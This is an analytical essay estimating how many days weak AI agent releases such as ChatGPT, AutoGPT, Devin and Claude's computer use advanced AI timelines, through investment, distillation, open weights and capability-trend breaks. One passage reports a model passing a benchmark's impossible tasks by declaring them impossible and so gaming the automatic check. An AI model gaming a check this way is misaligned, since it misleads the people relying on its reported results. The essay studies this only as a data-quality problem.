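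This makes Habryka's figure easier to defend. A spread of $100 billion could come from a hundred independent causes of $10 billion each, but from only four of $50 billion, so the objection still holds against very large claims. It also holds against claims about many causes that tend to occur together. The success of GPT-3, the founding of new laboratories and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI all pushed investment up, and each made the others more likely. Effects like these do not cancel out, so fewer of them fit within the spread. Even if a $10 billion effect from ChatGPT does fit, that is not evidence that the release had an effect of that size.

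### Converting investment into days

A simple formula shows how an increase in investment translates into time. Suppose the speed of AI progress is proportional to I^α, where I is investment and α measures how strongly progress responds to it. If investment rises by a fraction x, progress becomes (1 + x)^α times as fast, which for small x is about 1 + αx. In a year at that speed, the field makes αx years of extra progress, so the date of advanced AI comes forward by about

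365αx days.

If the speed of progress is proportional to investment raised to the power α, then with α = 0.5, investment has to quadruple to double the speed. α is probably below 1, at least in the short run. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano argued that the people most eager to scale up AI were already running short of computing power and trained scientists, so getting more people excited would add less and less.

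| Rise in investment, lasting one year | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 days | 4 days | 7 days |
| 5% | 5 days | 9 days | 18 days |
| 20% | 22 days | 37 days | 73 days |

With α = 0.5, one year of the 2 to 5% rise that Christiano accepted would bring advanced AI forward by four to nine days, close to his guess of less than a week for a one-year increase. His one to two weeks would require the increase to last between one and a half and two years. If each dollar counted three to five times as much, as Habryka guessed, the effective rise would be 6 to 25%, and one year of it would bring advanced AI forward by about 11 to 46 days. That is still less than eight weeks, so Habryka's estimate also requires the extra money to continue for longer or competition to add to the speedup.

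The last row of the table matters because the total may have been much smaller than Habryka thought. One participant in the discussion calculated that $50 billion a year would let a single company employ about 55,000 people on AI, with $2 of equipment for every $1 of salary. The big technology companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each, so the participant guessed that they were investing around $50 billion between them. The $10 billion would be 20% of that total. But if the total includes only the most relevant spending, the $10 billion should be reduced too, because some of it also went to projects that hardly affect frontier research. Habryka guessed that money for AI applications speeds up the timeline a tenth as much as money for research on general AI.

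The same formula gives an estimate for AutoGPT. Its company and AgentGPT's makers raised $16 million between them, at most 0.008% of Habryka's total. With α = 0.5, that much extra investment for one year brings advanced AI forward by at most about 20 minutes. If the excitement also led investors to put a hundred times as much into other agent companies, advanced AI would arrive at most about a day and a half sooner.

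### Capital spending since ChatGPT

If ChatGPT or any other release brought a lot of investment forward, some of it should appear in the accounts of the companies that build data centres. The table shows the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The first three figures are approximate totals from their accounts, and the last two were compiled by the Financial Times after the companies' first-quarter 2026 results.

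| Year | Combined capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2022 | about $150 billion |
| 2023 | about $150 billion |
| 2024 | about $230 billion |
| 2025 | about $410 billion |
| 2026 (planned) | about $725 billion |

Total spending did not rise in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT. The total includes warehouses and offices as well as computers, so this is weak evidence against a large effect. Amazon and Meta spent less that year while Microsoft spent about 40% more, and Nvidia's data-centre sales roughly tripled in its financial year to January 2024. Companies evidently moved money towards AI before they raised their overall spending.

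The steep rise came later, as models improved and AI companies' revenue grew. This is what one would expect if investment follows visible capability. It is also roughly what one would expect if hype about ChatGPT set off the investment, because a company needs time to find land, power and chips for a data centre. The totals are consistent with both explanations. Spending in 2026 is due to be 77% higher than in 2025, and if a rise that steep had started 15 weeks later, spending in 2026 would be about $110 billion lower. So if hype did set off the investment, ChatGPT's release was responsible for about ten times Habryka's $10 billion in 2026 alone.

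The four companies' spending totals are not evidence that weak agents increased investment. Anthropic released computer use, a desktop agent that failed most of its tasks, in October 2024, and the companies spent about $180 billion more in 2025 than in 2024. But they were building data centres for all their AI products, and many stronger releases came out in the same months. The agent may still have helped persuade a board that agents would one day need a lot of computing power.

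### How much of the gain remains

The estimates so far count days gained around the time of a release. Some of these days may be lost before advanced AI arrives, because later progress is slower than it would have been without the release. The *pass-through* is the share of days gained that remains.

Christiano's argument for a low pass-through is specifically about agents. In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models, but perhaps only millions in turning them into agents. He called this an *overhang*, meaning easy progress that nobody has made yet. If investors ignored agents for another two years and then took them seriously, developers would quickly find all the easy improvements. A company that finds some of them early speeds up the field for now, but leaves fewer to find later.

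*Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* guesses that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, with anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible. Half of the initial speedup would then last, with a range from a tenth to all of it. If hype over an agent sped up the field by four to nine days, the central guess implies a lasting speedup of two to four and a half days.

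Part of the loss comes from work that takes a certain amount of time no matter how impressive AI looks. Chip-makers have to improve their chips, new researchers have to finish their training, and companies have to adapt general tools to particular industries. Christiano expected this adaptation to make most general agent techniques obsolete in practice. Habryka disagreed with him about how agents would work, and thought developers would mostly train models directly on long tasks instead of building elaborate scaffolds. On either view, the early work on AutoGPT would have lost much of its value.

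Faster progress now can be offset by slower progress later, but the size of the offset depends on the kind of progress. Christiano pointed out that the average offset across all kinds has to be zero, because if everything happened a day earlier, advanced AI would also arrive exactly a day earlier. He thought that the offset is largest in neglected areas, since investment in them can grow quickly later. For more and better chips, he thought it is negative, so a day gained in chip production could bring advanced AI forward by more than a day.

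The effect of hype therefore depends on what the money buys. If a laboratory buys existing chips, it can train a bigger model next year, but the next increase has to wait until manufacturers produce more chips, and the one after that until they build more factories. If hype leads manufacturers to build those factories sooner, more of the gain is likely to last. AutoGPT's money went mainly into software, where Christiano expected slower progress later to partly offset any early speedup. Agents are far less neglected now than in 2023, so each day of speedup today probably slows later progress by less than half a day, though nobody appears to have updated his estimate.

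### Whether early gains compound

*Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a LessWrong post responding to Christiano, takes the opposite view. It argues that AI progress is roughly exponential in its early stages, so even a small gain now becomes a large one later. In the discussion of the post, one of its authors gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which grows by 20% a year and reaches about $12.4 billion after ten years.

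A reader replied that compounding of this kind doesn't bring the date forward any further. Suppose total investment starts at $200 billion and also grows by 20% a year. The extra $2 billion puts it 1% ahead, which is equal to 20 days of growth. After ten years the total is about $1,240 billion. The extra money has also grown about sixfold, so it is still 1% of the total and investment is still 20 days ahead.

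The reply also holds for capability. If capability C grows according to dC/dt = kC, a sudden gain moves the field to where it would have been some days later, and the field stays that many days ahead. The same is true of faster-than-exponential growth, as long as the speed of progress depends only on the current level of capability. The pass-through in such a model is 1, which supports the post over Christiano's figure of 0.5, but not the stronger claim that a lead in time grows.

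That requires a release to bring in something that the same progress would not have brought a little later. Hype could do this if investors became more excited than the technology justified and stayed that way. In the formula, an increase of 2 to 5% that lasted five years would bring advanced AI forward by 18 to 46 days instead of four to nine days. This is the most plausible form of Campos's argument, and it depends on how long the excitement lasts. AgentGPT's makers gave up on general agents within months. OpenAI's products kept improving and attracting money, but as time passed, investors may have increasingly been responding to the improvements rather than the original release.

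There is little direct evidence on whether a speedup in AI progress is offset by a later slowdown. Christiano thought that the previous ten years of AI supported his view that it is. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology to forecast AI, described an unpublished analysis in which large advances seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress, which would mean there is no offsetting slowdown. The researcher called the work very preliminary, with limited data and no rigorous statistics, and still thought Christiano was probably right.

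### Policy attention

Hype also reaches people who might slow AI down. Karnofsky argued that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, policymakers would have started paying attention later, and that the timing of hype may affect regulation more than research. A legislature may do nothing until the public is excited, while researchers at a well-funded laboratory can keep working regardless. If so, hype brings regulation sooner, which offsets some of the speedup from the investment it attracts.

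A small slowdown would cancel out the speedup in the lower estimates. Rules that made AI progress 1% slower for one year would delay advanced AI by about 3.7 days, about as much time as a 2% rise in investment would save with α = 0.5. The delay might not last either, since developers could catch up on postponed work once the rules lapsed.

But attention doesn't reliably lead to restrictions. Habryka feared that regulation would become harder once Microsoft and Google were both committed to AI. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that they can afford and smaller competitors can't, and that sudden changes in art and other work might make the public want a slowdown. A third was wary because greater awareness of AI's risks had arguably led some people to build it faster.

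AutoGPT prompted warnings as well as investment. In Kahn's article, Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, warned that it was easy to imagine such agents becoming difficult to control, and said their development deserved careful assessment. He thought the most immediate danger was that they would run up large bills. A weak agent can prompt people to think early about the risks of stronger ones, but governments have little reason to act if its worst known fault is running up large bills.

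## What can be copied from a weak model

If a program can tell which of an agent's attempts succeeded, another developer can train its own model on the successes, even if the agent fails six times in seven. The developer can discard the failures, whereas a customer has to find them and redo the work. The developer can also recreate the agent's scaffold or adopt the tests and interfaces that people build for such agents. None of this requires anyone to get useful work out of the agent or pay much for it, so the premises about research use and revenue don't rule out this kind of copying.

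### What a successful attempt costs

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. An agent's outputs are *trajectories*, each a step-by-step record of one attempt at a task. A developer copying an agent prepares thousands of tasks and has the teacher attempt each one, often several times. The developer then trains the student to imitate the attempts that pass an automatic check.

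Claude's first desktop agent succeeded on only 14.9% of OSWorld tasks. That made it nearly useless to customers but only about five times as expensive to copy as an agent that succeeds 72% of the time, about as often as a person. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, getting one success to copy takes 1/p attempts on average and costs c/p. At $1 an attempt, that is $6.71 for the first agent and $1.39 for the second. Ten thousand successes would cost about $67,000 or $14,000, and a company that trains AI models can easily afford either.

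The quality of the check matters more when the teacher is weak. Suppose the check wrongly passes a share f of the failed attempts. The correct share of what the developer keeps is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If the checker wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts (f = 0.05), about 78% of the weak agent's accepted attempts are correct, compared with 98% of the strong agent's. Real checkers can be much less accurate. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes a small web agent that Microsoft trained on 145,000 trajectories from larger models, using other AI models as checkers. Measured against human judgements, the checkers had a false positive rate of 16.7%. At that rate, only 51% of the weak agent's accepted attempts would be correct, compared with 94% of the strong agent's.

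Awadallah and colleagues put the cost at about $1 per verified trajectory. But the share of attempts that passed ranged from 3% for flight searches to 43% for simple tasks on a broad sample of websites, so each verified trajectory must have cost far more for hard tasks than for easy ones.

An agent can also pass a check without doing anything useful. OSWorld contains 30 impossible tasks, which an agent passes by declaring them impossible. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (He, Jin and Liu, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, passed 86.7% of these tasks but only 4.4% of the feasible ones. A developer that trained a student model on all of Qwen's passing attempts would mostly be teaching it to declare tasks impossible.

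Distillation works only for tasks whose results a program can check fairly reliably. The teacher model must also be better than the student at something, though it doesn't have to be good enough for customers.

### Copying programming agents

Programming meets the first condition well because software usually comes with tests. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected 2,438 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with tests that show whether a change solves it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made roughly 6,000 attempts and succeeded in 491. GPT-4o produced 424 of the successes, although it solved only 5 to 9% of the tasks, depending on the settings. An agent with that success rate takes up more of most users' time than it saves.

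Training on the 491 successes was enough to raise the student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, another open Alibaba model, from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Pan and colleagues say an attempt usually costs $1 or more, so the successes cost at least $12 each, or about $6,000 in total.

The experiment used the Claude model that Anthropic had released alongside computer use two months earlier. The model solved 29.1% of an easier subset of the tasks. The release therefore gave others training material almost at once, but for programming, which was already the model's strength.

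Pan and colleagues also tried adding 868 of the student's own successes to the training data. On a smaller set of problems, that model scored 8.7%, compared with 15.3% for the model trained only on the teachers' successes. In a more restrictive scaffold, a smaller model improved from 7% to 10% by training on its own successes. So a developer can sometimes improve a model without a teacher, but in this case even a teacher that mostly failed was much better than none.

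In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) got better results with a stronger teacher. They made 50,000 tasks, mostly by introducing bugs into working programs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to fix some of them, and 36% of its 17,906 attempts succeeded. Training on 5,016 of these successes raised the same Qwen model's score from about 7% to 40.2%. When trained instead on 500 successes from older models, it reached 28.2%, well above what Pan and colleagues achieved with about as many. The choice of tasks therefore accounts for some of the improvement.

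Yang and colleagues discarded some of the successes because repeated solutions to easy tasks made the student worse. A weak agent solves mostly easy tasks, so its successes, which already cost more, are probably also less useful for training.

Open programming agents kept improving. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reported that training on a larger collection of real tasks raised a newer Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%. About ten months earlier, Yang and colleagues listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 58.2%, though possibly with a different scaffold.

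### Copying desktop agents

Desktop tasks take longer to run and are harder to check, but both problems can be worked around. Yanheng He and colleagues started with 312 trajectories, which two people recorded in a single day at about three minutes each. For every step, they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for nine alternative actions. Training on the enlarged set raised Qwen2.5-VL-72B's success rate on a collection of Windows tasks from 14.9% to 36.0%, slightly above Claude's 32.6%.

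Training on the human trajectories alone raised the score only to 17.2%. Training on 3,120 complete attempts by Claude raised it to 26.2%, but these took about 900 hours to collect, compared with 3 hours for the single-step suggestions. Asking for single steps also makes it easier to copy a weak agent. An agent that would not have reached the right screen by itself can still suggest a sensible next click once a person has got there, so c/p may overstate how much it takes to copy what the agent knows.

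However, the experiment also shows that copiers have alternatives to a weak model. A three-minute demonstration by a person paid $30 an hour costs $1.50, while a success from the weak agent costs $6.71. *Watch and Learn* (2025) derived 53,000 trajectories from online videos and used them to train several open agents, which improved. A weak release matters to copiers only to the extent that it adds to these other sources, though Claude's suggestions did add a lot in the experiment with human trajectories.

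In *OS-Wizard*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) report the largest improvement. They trained agents to use specialised software, such as programs for displaying molecules and analysing maps. On ScienceBoard, a test of such work, the teacher models scored 42.6% (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol), 18.3% (OpenAI's GPT-5.5) and 8.3% (Moonshot's Kimi K2.5). The student, Qwen3.5-27B, went from 5.9% to 64.1%, higher than any of its teachers and the 59.8% reported for people.

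Some of what the student learned came from sources other than the teachers. While collecting trajectories, the teachers could consult tutorials and type commands directly into the programs instead of clicking through menus. In a comparison using 20,000 training steps, the student reached 55.0% when the data included such commands and 26.6% when it didn't. On ordinary desktop tasks in OSWorld, the full training raised the student's score only from 39.1% to 42.9%.

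| Experiment | Teacher | Trajectories | Student before | Student after | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 491 | 7.0% | 20.6% | 53.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | about 7% | 40.2% | 58.2% |
| He and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two people | 312, enlarged | 14.9% | 36.0% | 32.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.5 | 10,919 | 5.9% | 64.1% | 42.6% |

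The scores in the first two rows are for SWE-bench Verified, and the 53.0% comes from Yang and colleagues. The scores in the other rows are for the Windows tasks and ScienceBoard.

Developers often use teacher models that mostly fail. *Gym-Anything* (2026) gave Kimi K2.5 up to four attempts at each of 10,000 tasks and collected only about 2,000 successes, which it used to train a much smaller model. A teacher can also help by commenting on attempts it didn't make. *ComputerSD* (2026) used Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, to annotate trajectories to help train a model that gives feedback to smaller agents.

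The results may overstate how much general ability the students gained. *OpenComputer* (2026) tested small open agents on new desktop tasks. One that had scored 52.3% on OSWorld scored 5.7%, and another fell from 46.1% to 10.9%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 68.3% on the new tasks. These agents may not have been trained by distillation, but the drops show that an agent can score well on one test and still do poorly on other software.

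A copier might also have got much of the improvement by waiting for a newer model. Qwen3.8-27B, released about six months after Qwen3.5, scored 42.0% on ScienceBoard without the special training. Its gain over Qwen3.5 was about 60% of the gain that Liu and colleagues achieved.

### Accusations of large-scale copying

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It claimed that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and that MiniMax was responsible for most of the exchanges. The same month, OpenAI told members of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. Both accusers compete with the companies they accused, and outsiders can't check the account records.

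Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) roughly estimates how much text MiniMax collected. If it had 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), the total was about 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil its reasoning model R1 into smaller models.

These accusations are about strong models, so they are little help in estimating how much anyone would gain from a weak one. They do suggest that copiers respond quickly to releases. Anthropic claimed that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

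Distillation requires access to the teacher model. A developer that shows videos of an agent but keeps it closed may still excite investors and worry competitors, but it gives competitors nothing to train on. Closed access prevents distillation more reliably than it prevents the other ways a weak release might speed up other developers.

### Devin and its imitators

A scaffold is easier to copy than a model's skill, because a developer can often rebuild it from a description. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it presented as an AI software engineer. Devin solved 13.86% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, where the best earlier system working without help had solved about 2%. Cognition gave access only to selected users at first and began selling Devin more widely in December for $500 a month.

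Devin was far from useful for many tasks. Three researchers at the company Answer.AI used it for a month and reported in January 2025 that it had failed at 14 of 20 tasks and succeeded at three, with three unclear results. They couldn't predict which tasks it would complete.

By then, people had been imitating Devin for ten months. Within days of its announcement, volunteers, most of whom hadn't used Devin, started an open-source project to reproduce it called OpenDevin. They later renamed it OpenHands, and Pan and colleagues trained their best-known agents in it. But OpenHands's main agent used CodeAct, a method in which the model acts by writing and running code. Xingyao Wang, one of the project's leaders, had published CodeAct with colleagues in February, before anyone outside Cognition had heard much about Devin.

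SWE-agent, another open programming agent, came out three weeks after Devin and solved about 12% of SWE-bench. The Princeton group that had published SWE-bench the previous October built it. They almost certainly started before Devin was announced, because three weeks is very little time to build and evaluate such a system. Without Devin, the field would probably still have had an open agent of similar strength within weeks. OpenDevin got its name and probably most of its first volunteers from Devin, but neither project needed Devin for the basic method.

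A good scaffold can greatly improve a weak model's results. In the OpenHands scaffold, the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 3.0% of SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the test. In Moatless Tools, a scaffold that leads the model through fixed stages, it solved 19.0%, more than the 15.3% it reached in OpenHands after Pan and colleagues trained it on the teachers' successes. A developer with a weak model may therefore gain more from copying a good scaffold than from distillation. This advantage probably shrinks as models improve, since stronger models need less guidance.

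### Tests and interfaces

People also build shared tools for a new kind of agent, and these may help every developer. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) combines 12 tests for desktop, browser and phone agents in one system, with more than 30,000 checkable tasks and support for 14 families of models. It includes a cheaper imitation of OSWorld's desktop. Developers can use the same tasks to measure an agent, produce trajectories for distillation, or train a model by trial and error.

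Leading developers can use such tasks even if they have nothing to learn from the weak agent itself. Shared tests are therefore a more plausible way than distillation for a weak release to affect the frontier. But it is hard to show that a release caused the tests to be created. SWE-bench existed before Devin, and OSWorld before Claude's computer use. Both products made people more interested in the tests, which may have led to more of them, but researchers had already seen the need.

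### Catching up and moving the frontier

Most copying helps developers that are behind. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The newsletter discusses whether such companies could make up the difference by copying.

Epoch AI doubts that copying methods is enough for followers to catch up, because the leader can also read their papers and hire their researchers. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

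Distillation favours followers more clearly. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it lets them get several times as much out of their computing power, but the evidence is thin. The open model Olmo 3 beat comparable models after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. If distillation tripled a follower's efficiency, a tenfold disadvantage in computing power would effectively shrink to about 3.3-fold.

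The student's size also limits what it can learn. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A student with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI adds that developers still need large-scale trial-and-error training to make a model reason well in many settings, and that leading developers can keep their best models private.

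These estimates concern strong teachers with broad abilities. A weak desktop agent can teach a follower one skill, and perhaps only the easy parts of it. Even if that brings the follower from eight months behind the leader to six, the leader will automate AI research on the same date unless it hurries because its competitor is closer, or the follower gets close enough to overtake it with an idea of its own. Epoch AI considers it unlikely, though not impossible, that a follower with so much less computing power would overtake the leader.

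A leading developer saves very little by copying a weak agent. Suppose its own desktop agent succeeds 10% of the time and a competitor releases one that succeeds 14.9% of the time. At $1 an attempt, each success costs $10 with its own agent and $6.71 with the competitor's, so collecting ten thousand successes from the competitor's agent saves about $33,000. Those successes may include some tasks that the developer's own agent never solves, which would make them worth more than this saving. But the developer would have to break the competitor's terms of service to train on them, and it can pay people to demonstrate some of those tasks instead.

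### Open weights

Copying becomes much easier when a developer releases a model's weights, the parameters that anyone can download, run and train further. Someone copying the model no longer needs an account that the developer could close. They can also see the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone. And they can skip distillation by starting from the model itself.

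The students in all four rows of the table were open Qwen models, and most of the academic groups could not have trained a comparable model from scratch. Two of the four experiments started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, even though its success rate as an agent in OpenHands was only about half what Claude's first desktop agent achieved on a different set of tasks. A weak model with open weights can therefore be more useful to other developers than a somewhat better one that they can only rent.

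What can be copied still mostly helps followers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones, and says the gap has stayed about the same for several years. It argues that people who have a model's weights "can use it but not improve upon it", because improving a model takes so much computing power. That claim is too strong for narrow skills, since Liu and colleagues made an open model about eleven times as successful with scientific software. It is much closer to the truth for general ability, which would let a follower overtake the leaders.

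Open models can still affect the frontier through the ideas outsiders develop with them. After the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion became public in 2022, outsiders developed ControlNet, which lets users specify a figure's pose or the outlines of a picture. Leading developers can adopt such techniques even if the original model was weak. Outsiders can test many ideas for agent scaffolds with only paid access to a model, so for agents, open weights matter mainly for ideas about training.

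If Anthropic had published the weights of its October 2024 model, followers would have had its desktop skills and its much better programming skills at once, and Anthropic could not have undone the release. OpenAI and Google would have gained less from the desktop skills because both were already building agents, but they could have studied the model in detail to find anything Anthropic did better.

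## How to estimate a release's effect on timelines

A developer deciding whether to release a weak agent would like to know how many days sooner the release will bring advanced AI. A rough estimate needs a clearly stated comparison and three quantities, two of which can be based on evidence and one of which is currently a guess.

### Choosing the comparison

The question "What if Anthropic had not released computer use?" could mean that Anthropic never released a desktop agent, or that it released the same one some months later. These two scenarios can give different estimates of the release's effect, and a decision to wait usually involves the delay.

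Suppose a developer delays its agent by N days, and someone else would have released a comparable one after s days. The delay can affect the rest of the field only for N or s days, whichever is shorter. If Anthropic had delayed computer use by 30 days, other developers would have gone without it for 30 days. If it had delayed by a year, they would have gone without it only until a competitor released a comparable agent, and the rest of the delay would have affected mainly Anthropic.

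The estimate also depends on when the developer would have released its next model if it had not released this one. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet 125 days after computer use. Keeping that date fixed assumes that Anthropic would have finished the model on the same day without the feedback and money from computer use customers. This is reasonable if the product earned little. If its revenue funds the next training run, the assumption is a bad one, and the estimate should include any change to the developer's own schedule.

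In both scenarios, Anthropic still builds the agent. Someone who thinks it should never have built one needs to compare against a scenario where it didn't, which would probably give a larger estimate of the effect.

### The three quantities

The first quantity is the lead time s, in days. The second, q, is the share of the field's progress during those days that depended on the release. The third is the pass-through f. The release then brings advanced AI forward by about

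s × q × f days.

Without the release, the field would have made only a fraction 1 − q of the progress it made during the lead time of s days. By the time a comparable release came out, it would have been s × q days behind. Some of that gap would have closed later, so only the fraction f that would have remained counts.

The earlier formula for investment, 365αx, works the same way before pass-through. Its lead time is a year, and its q is approximately αx.

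If a release has no effect after its lead time, it can't bring advanced AI forward by more than s days. This lets us use the formula to check other people's guesses. GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT. If that was ChatGPT's lead time, Christiano's guess of one to four weeks implies that q × f was between 0.07 and 0.27. Habryka's guess of 8 to 16 weeks implies 0.54 to 1.08, which requires either that nearly all progress that winter depended on ChatGPT or that some effect outlasted GPT-4's release.

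### The estimate for computer use

Google showed Project Mariner 50 days after Anthropic released computer use, and OpenAI released Operator 93 days after Anthropic's release. Hardly anyone could use Mariner, but people could learn from its announcement that a second large company had a working browser agent. Anthropic's lead time is therefore fairly estimated at 50 days for what rivals learned from its release, and at 93 days for anything that required access to an agent.

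For the pass-through, Christiano's central guess for work on agents was 0.5. Nobody has measured q, so the values in the table are assumptions.

| Assumed q | How much faster the release made the whole field | Effect with s = 50 | Effect with s = 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 6 hours | 11 hours |
| 0.05 | 5% | about 1 day | about 2 days |
| 0.3 | 43% | about 7 days | 14 days |

The second column follows from q, since the field moved 1/(1 − q) times as fast as it would have without the release. A q of 0.3 is extreme because it means that one clumsy desktop agent made AI research everywhere 43% faster for three months. Researchers at frontier companies thought at the time that all their AI tools together were speeding up algorithmic progress by 10 to 20%, so fourteen days is best treated as a ceiling.

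Even a q of 0.05 may be too high. By the earlier calculation, using the agent for research made AI progress at most about 0.3% faster, which adds almost nothing to q. The rest would have to come mostly from rivals that moved staff and chips to agents, or from new funding. Suppose a tenth of the field's progress towards advanced AI came from work on agents that autumn, and the release made this work 10% faster. Then q is about 0.01 and the effect is less than half a day. For the same 10% speedup to give a q of 0.05, about half of the field's progress would have to come from work on agents.

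Some of the inputs are also much more uncertain than others. The two lead times differ by less than a factor of two, while Christiano's range for the pass-through runs from 0.1 to 1, a factor of ten, and the table's values for q differ by a factor of 30. The release brought advanced AI forward by about an hour if all three are at their lowest, and by four weeks if all three are at their highest. Knowing how many people OpenAI and Google had working on agents in September and December 2024, and how much computing power those people had, would narrow this range a lot, whereas dating the companies' launches more carefully would hardly narrow it.

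### Errors in the lead time

If Claude's release led OpenAI to release Operator sooner, 93 days is too short, but correcting it would change the estimate little. For example, if Operator would otherwise have come out 30 days later, the estimated effect with q = 0.05 would rise from 2.3 to 3.1 days. If the attacks on Claude instead made OpenAI more cautious and delayed Operator, 93 days is too long.

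Before a release, a developer can't know when its rivals will respond, so it has to use a typical figure. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* provides one, based on how long models have led the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the typical lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest in that period was just over three months, held by OpenAI's o1.

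Seven weeks is almost exactly the gap between computer use and Mariner. But the index measures how long rivals take to beat a model's general ability, and a comparable release only has to match a particular skill. A rival may match that skill sooner, or take much longer if nobody else is working on that kind of product. Seven-week lead times may also be partly a result of racing.

### Looking for a break in the trend

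If a release sped up the field, AI models should have improved faster afterwards, so one could look for a bend in graphs of their capabilities. Two series go back far enough to be worth checking: the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index started rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and that time horizons started growing 40% faster that October. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reported that the best score's rate of increase went from about 8 points a year to about 15.

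Epoch AI warns that its estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so nearly all the data on the trend before it is poor, and testing for a break in the trend at its launch would mean little.

After AutoGPT came out in March 2023, the best score on Epoch AI's index barely rose for 11 months. In Epoch AI's later figures, GPT-4 has 126.2 points and Claude 3 Opus, from February 2024, has 126.5. This is only mild evidence against a large, immediate effect, because companies had planned some of that year's models before AutoGPT existed, and the index can't include models that nobody outside the companies has tested.

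Anthropic's release of computer use can't have caused the index's break in April 2024, which came six months earlier. The break in time horizons came in the same month as computer use, but that coincidence can mislead, because OpenAI had released o1-preview six weeks before, on 12 September. The best score on the index rose from 136.6 points in September to 142.7 in December, which is about five months of progress at the recent pace. The whole rise came from OpenAI's o1, the full version of o1-preview.

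The date of the break is uncertain. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a LessWrong post, fitted two straight lines to METR's data and repeated the fit thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. In the post's discussion, a reader who had worked with this method predicted that the date of the break would move around. The middle 90% of the fitted dates ran from January 2023 to May 2024, with a median in April 2024. AutoGPT's release falls inside that range, but so do many other events. Epoch AI's date of October 2024 falls outside it.

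Part of the bend could come from the test itself. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of METR's method, found that the time a task takes people is, overall, a good guide to its difficulty for AI, but that the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's time horizon was about 4 minutes. If horizons doubled every seven months from there, the best models would have passed 30 minutes in late 2024. Steady progress could therefore appear to speed up or slow down during the period that matters here.

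### Other causes of the acceleration

Even if an acceleration is real and well dated, a weak agent is unlikely to have caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later models. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, METR's time horizons and a combined score for mathematics. For these three, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models such as o1 and another for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

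Within a few months, developers let models use more computing power on each answer, trained them to write out their reasoning, and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Epoch AI does not claim to separate the effects of these changes. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, attributes the faster growth in time horizons to rising spending on reinforcement learning. It predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that spending makes up a sizeable fraction of the total and can't keep rising as fast.

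The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such tasks. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A new training method that depends on checkable answers would produce this pattern. A general increase in money and people after a release would more likely bring small improvements on all kinds of tasks. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a small acceleration.

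A release could still have contributed indirectly, for example if excitement over ChatGPT brought in the money for the chips that developers later used for reinforcement learning. The graphs can't show whether this happened.

### Why the graphs can't show a small effect

The effects in the table are far too small for these tests to detect. Epoch AI puts progress on the index at 14 points a year since September 2024, so two weeks of progress is about half a point. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released with computer use scored 134.3, with a 90% interval from 129.9 to 138.7. That interval is about 16 times as wide as the largest effect.

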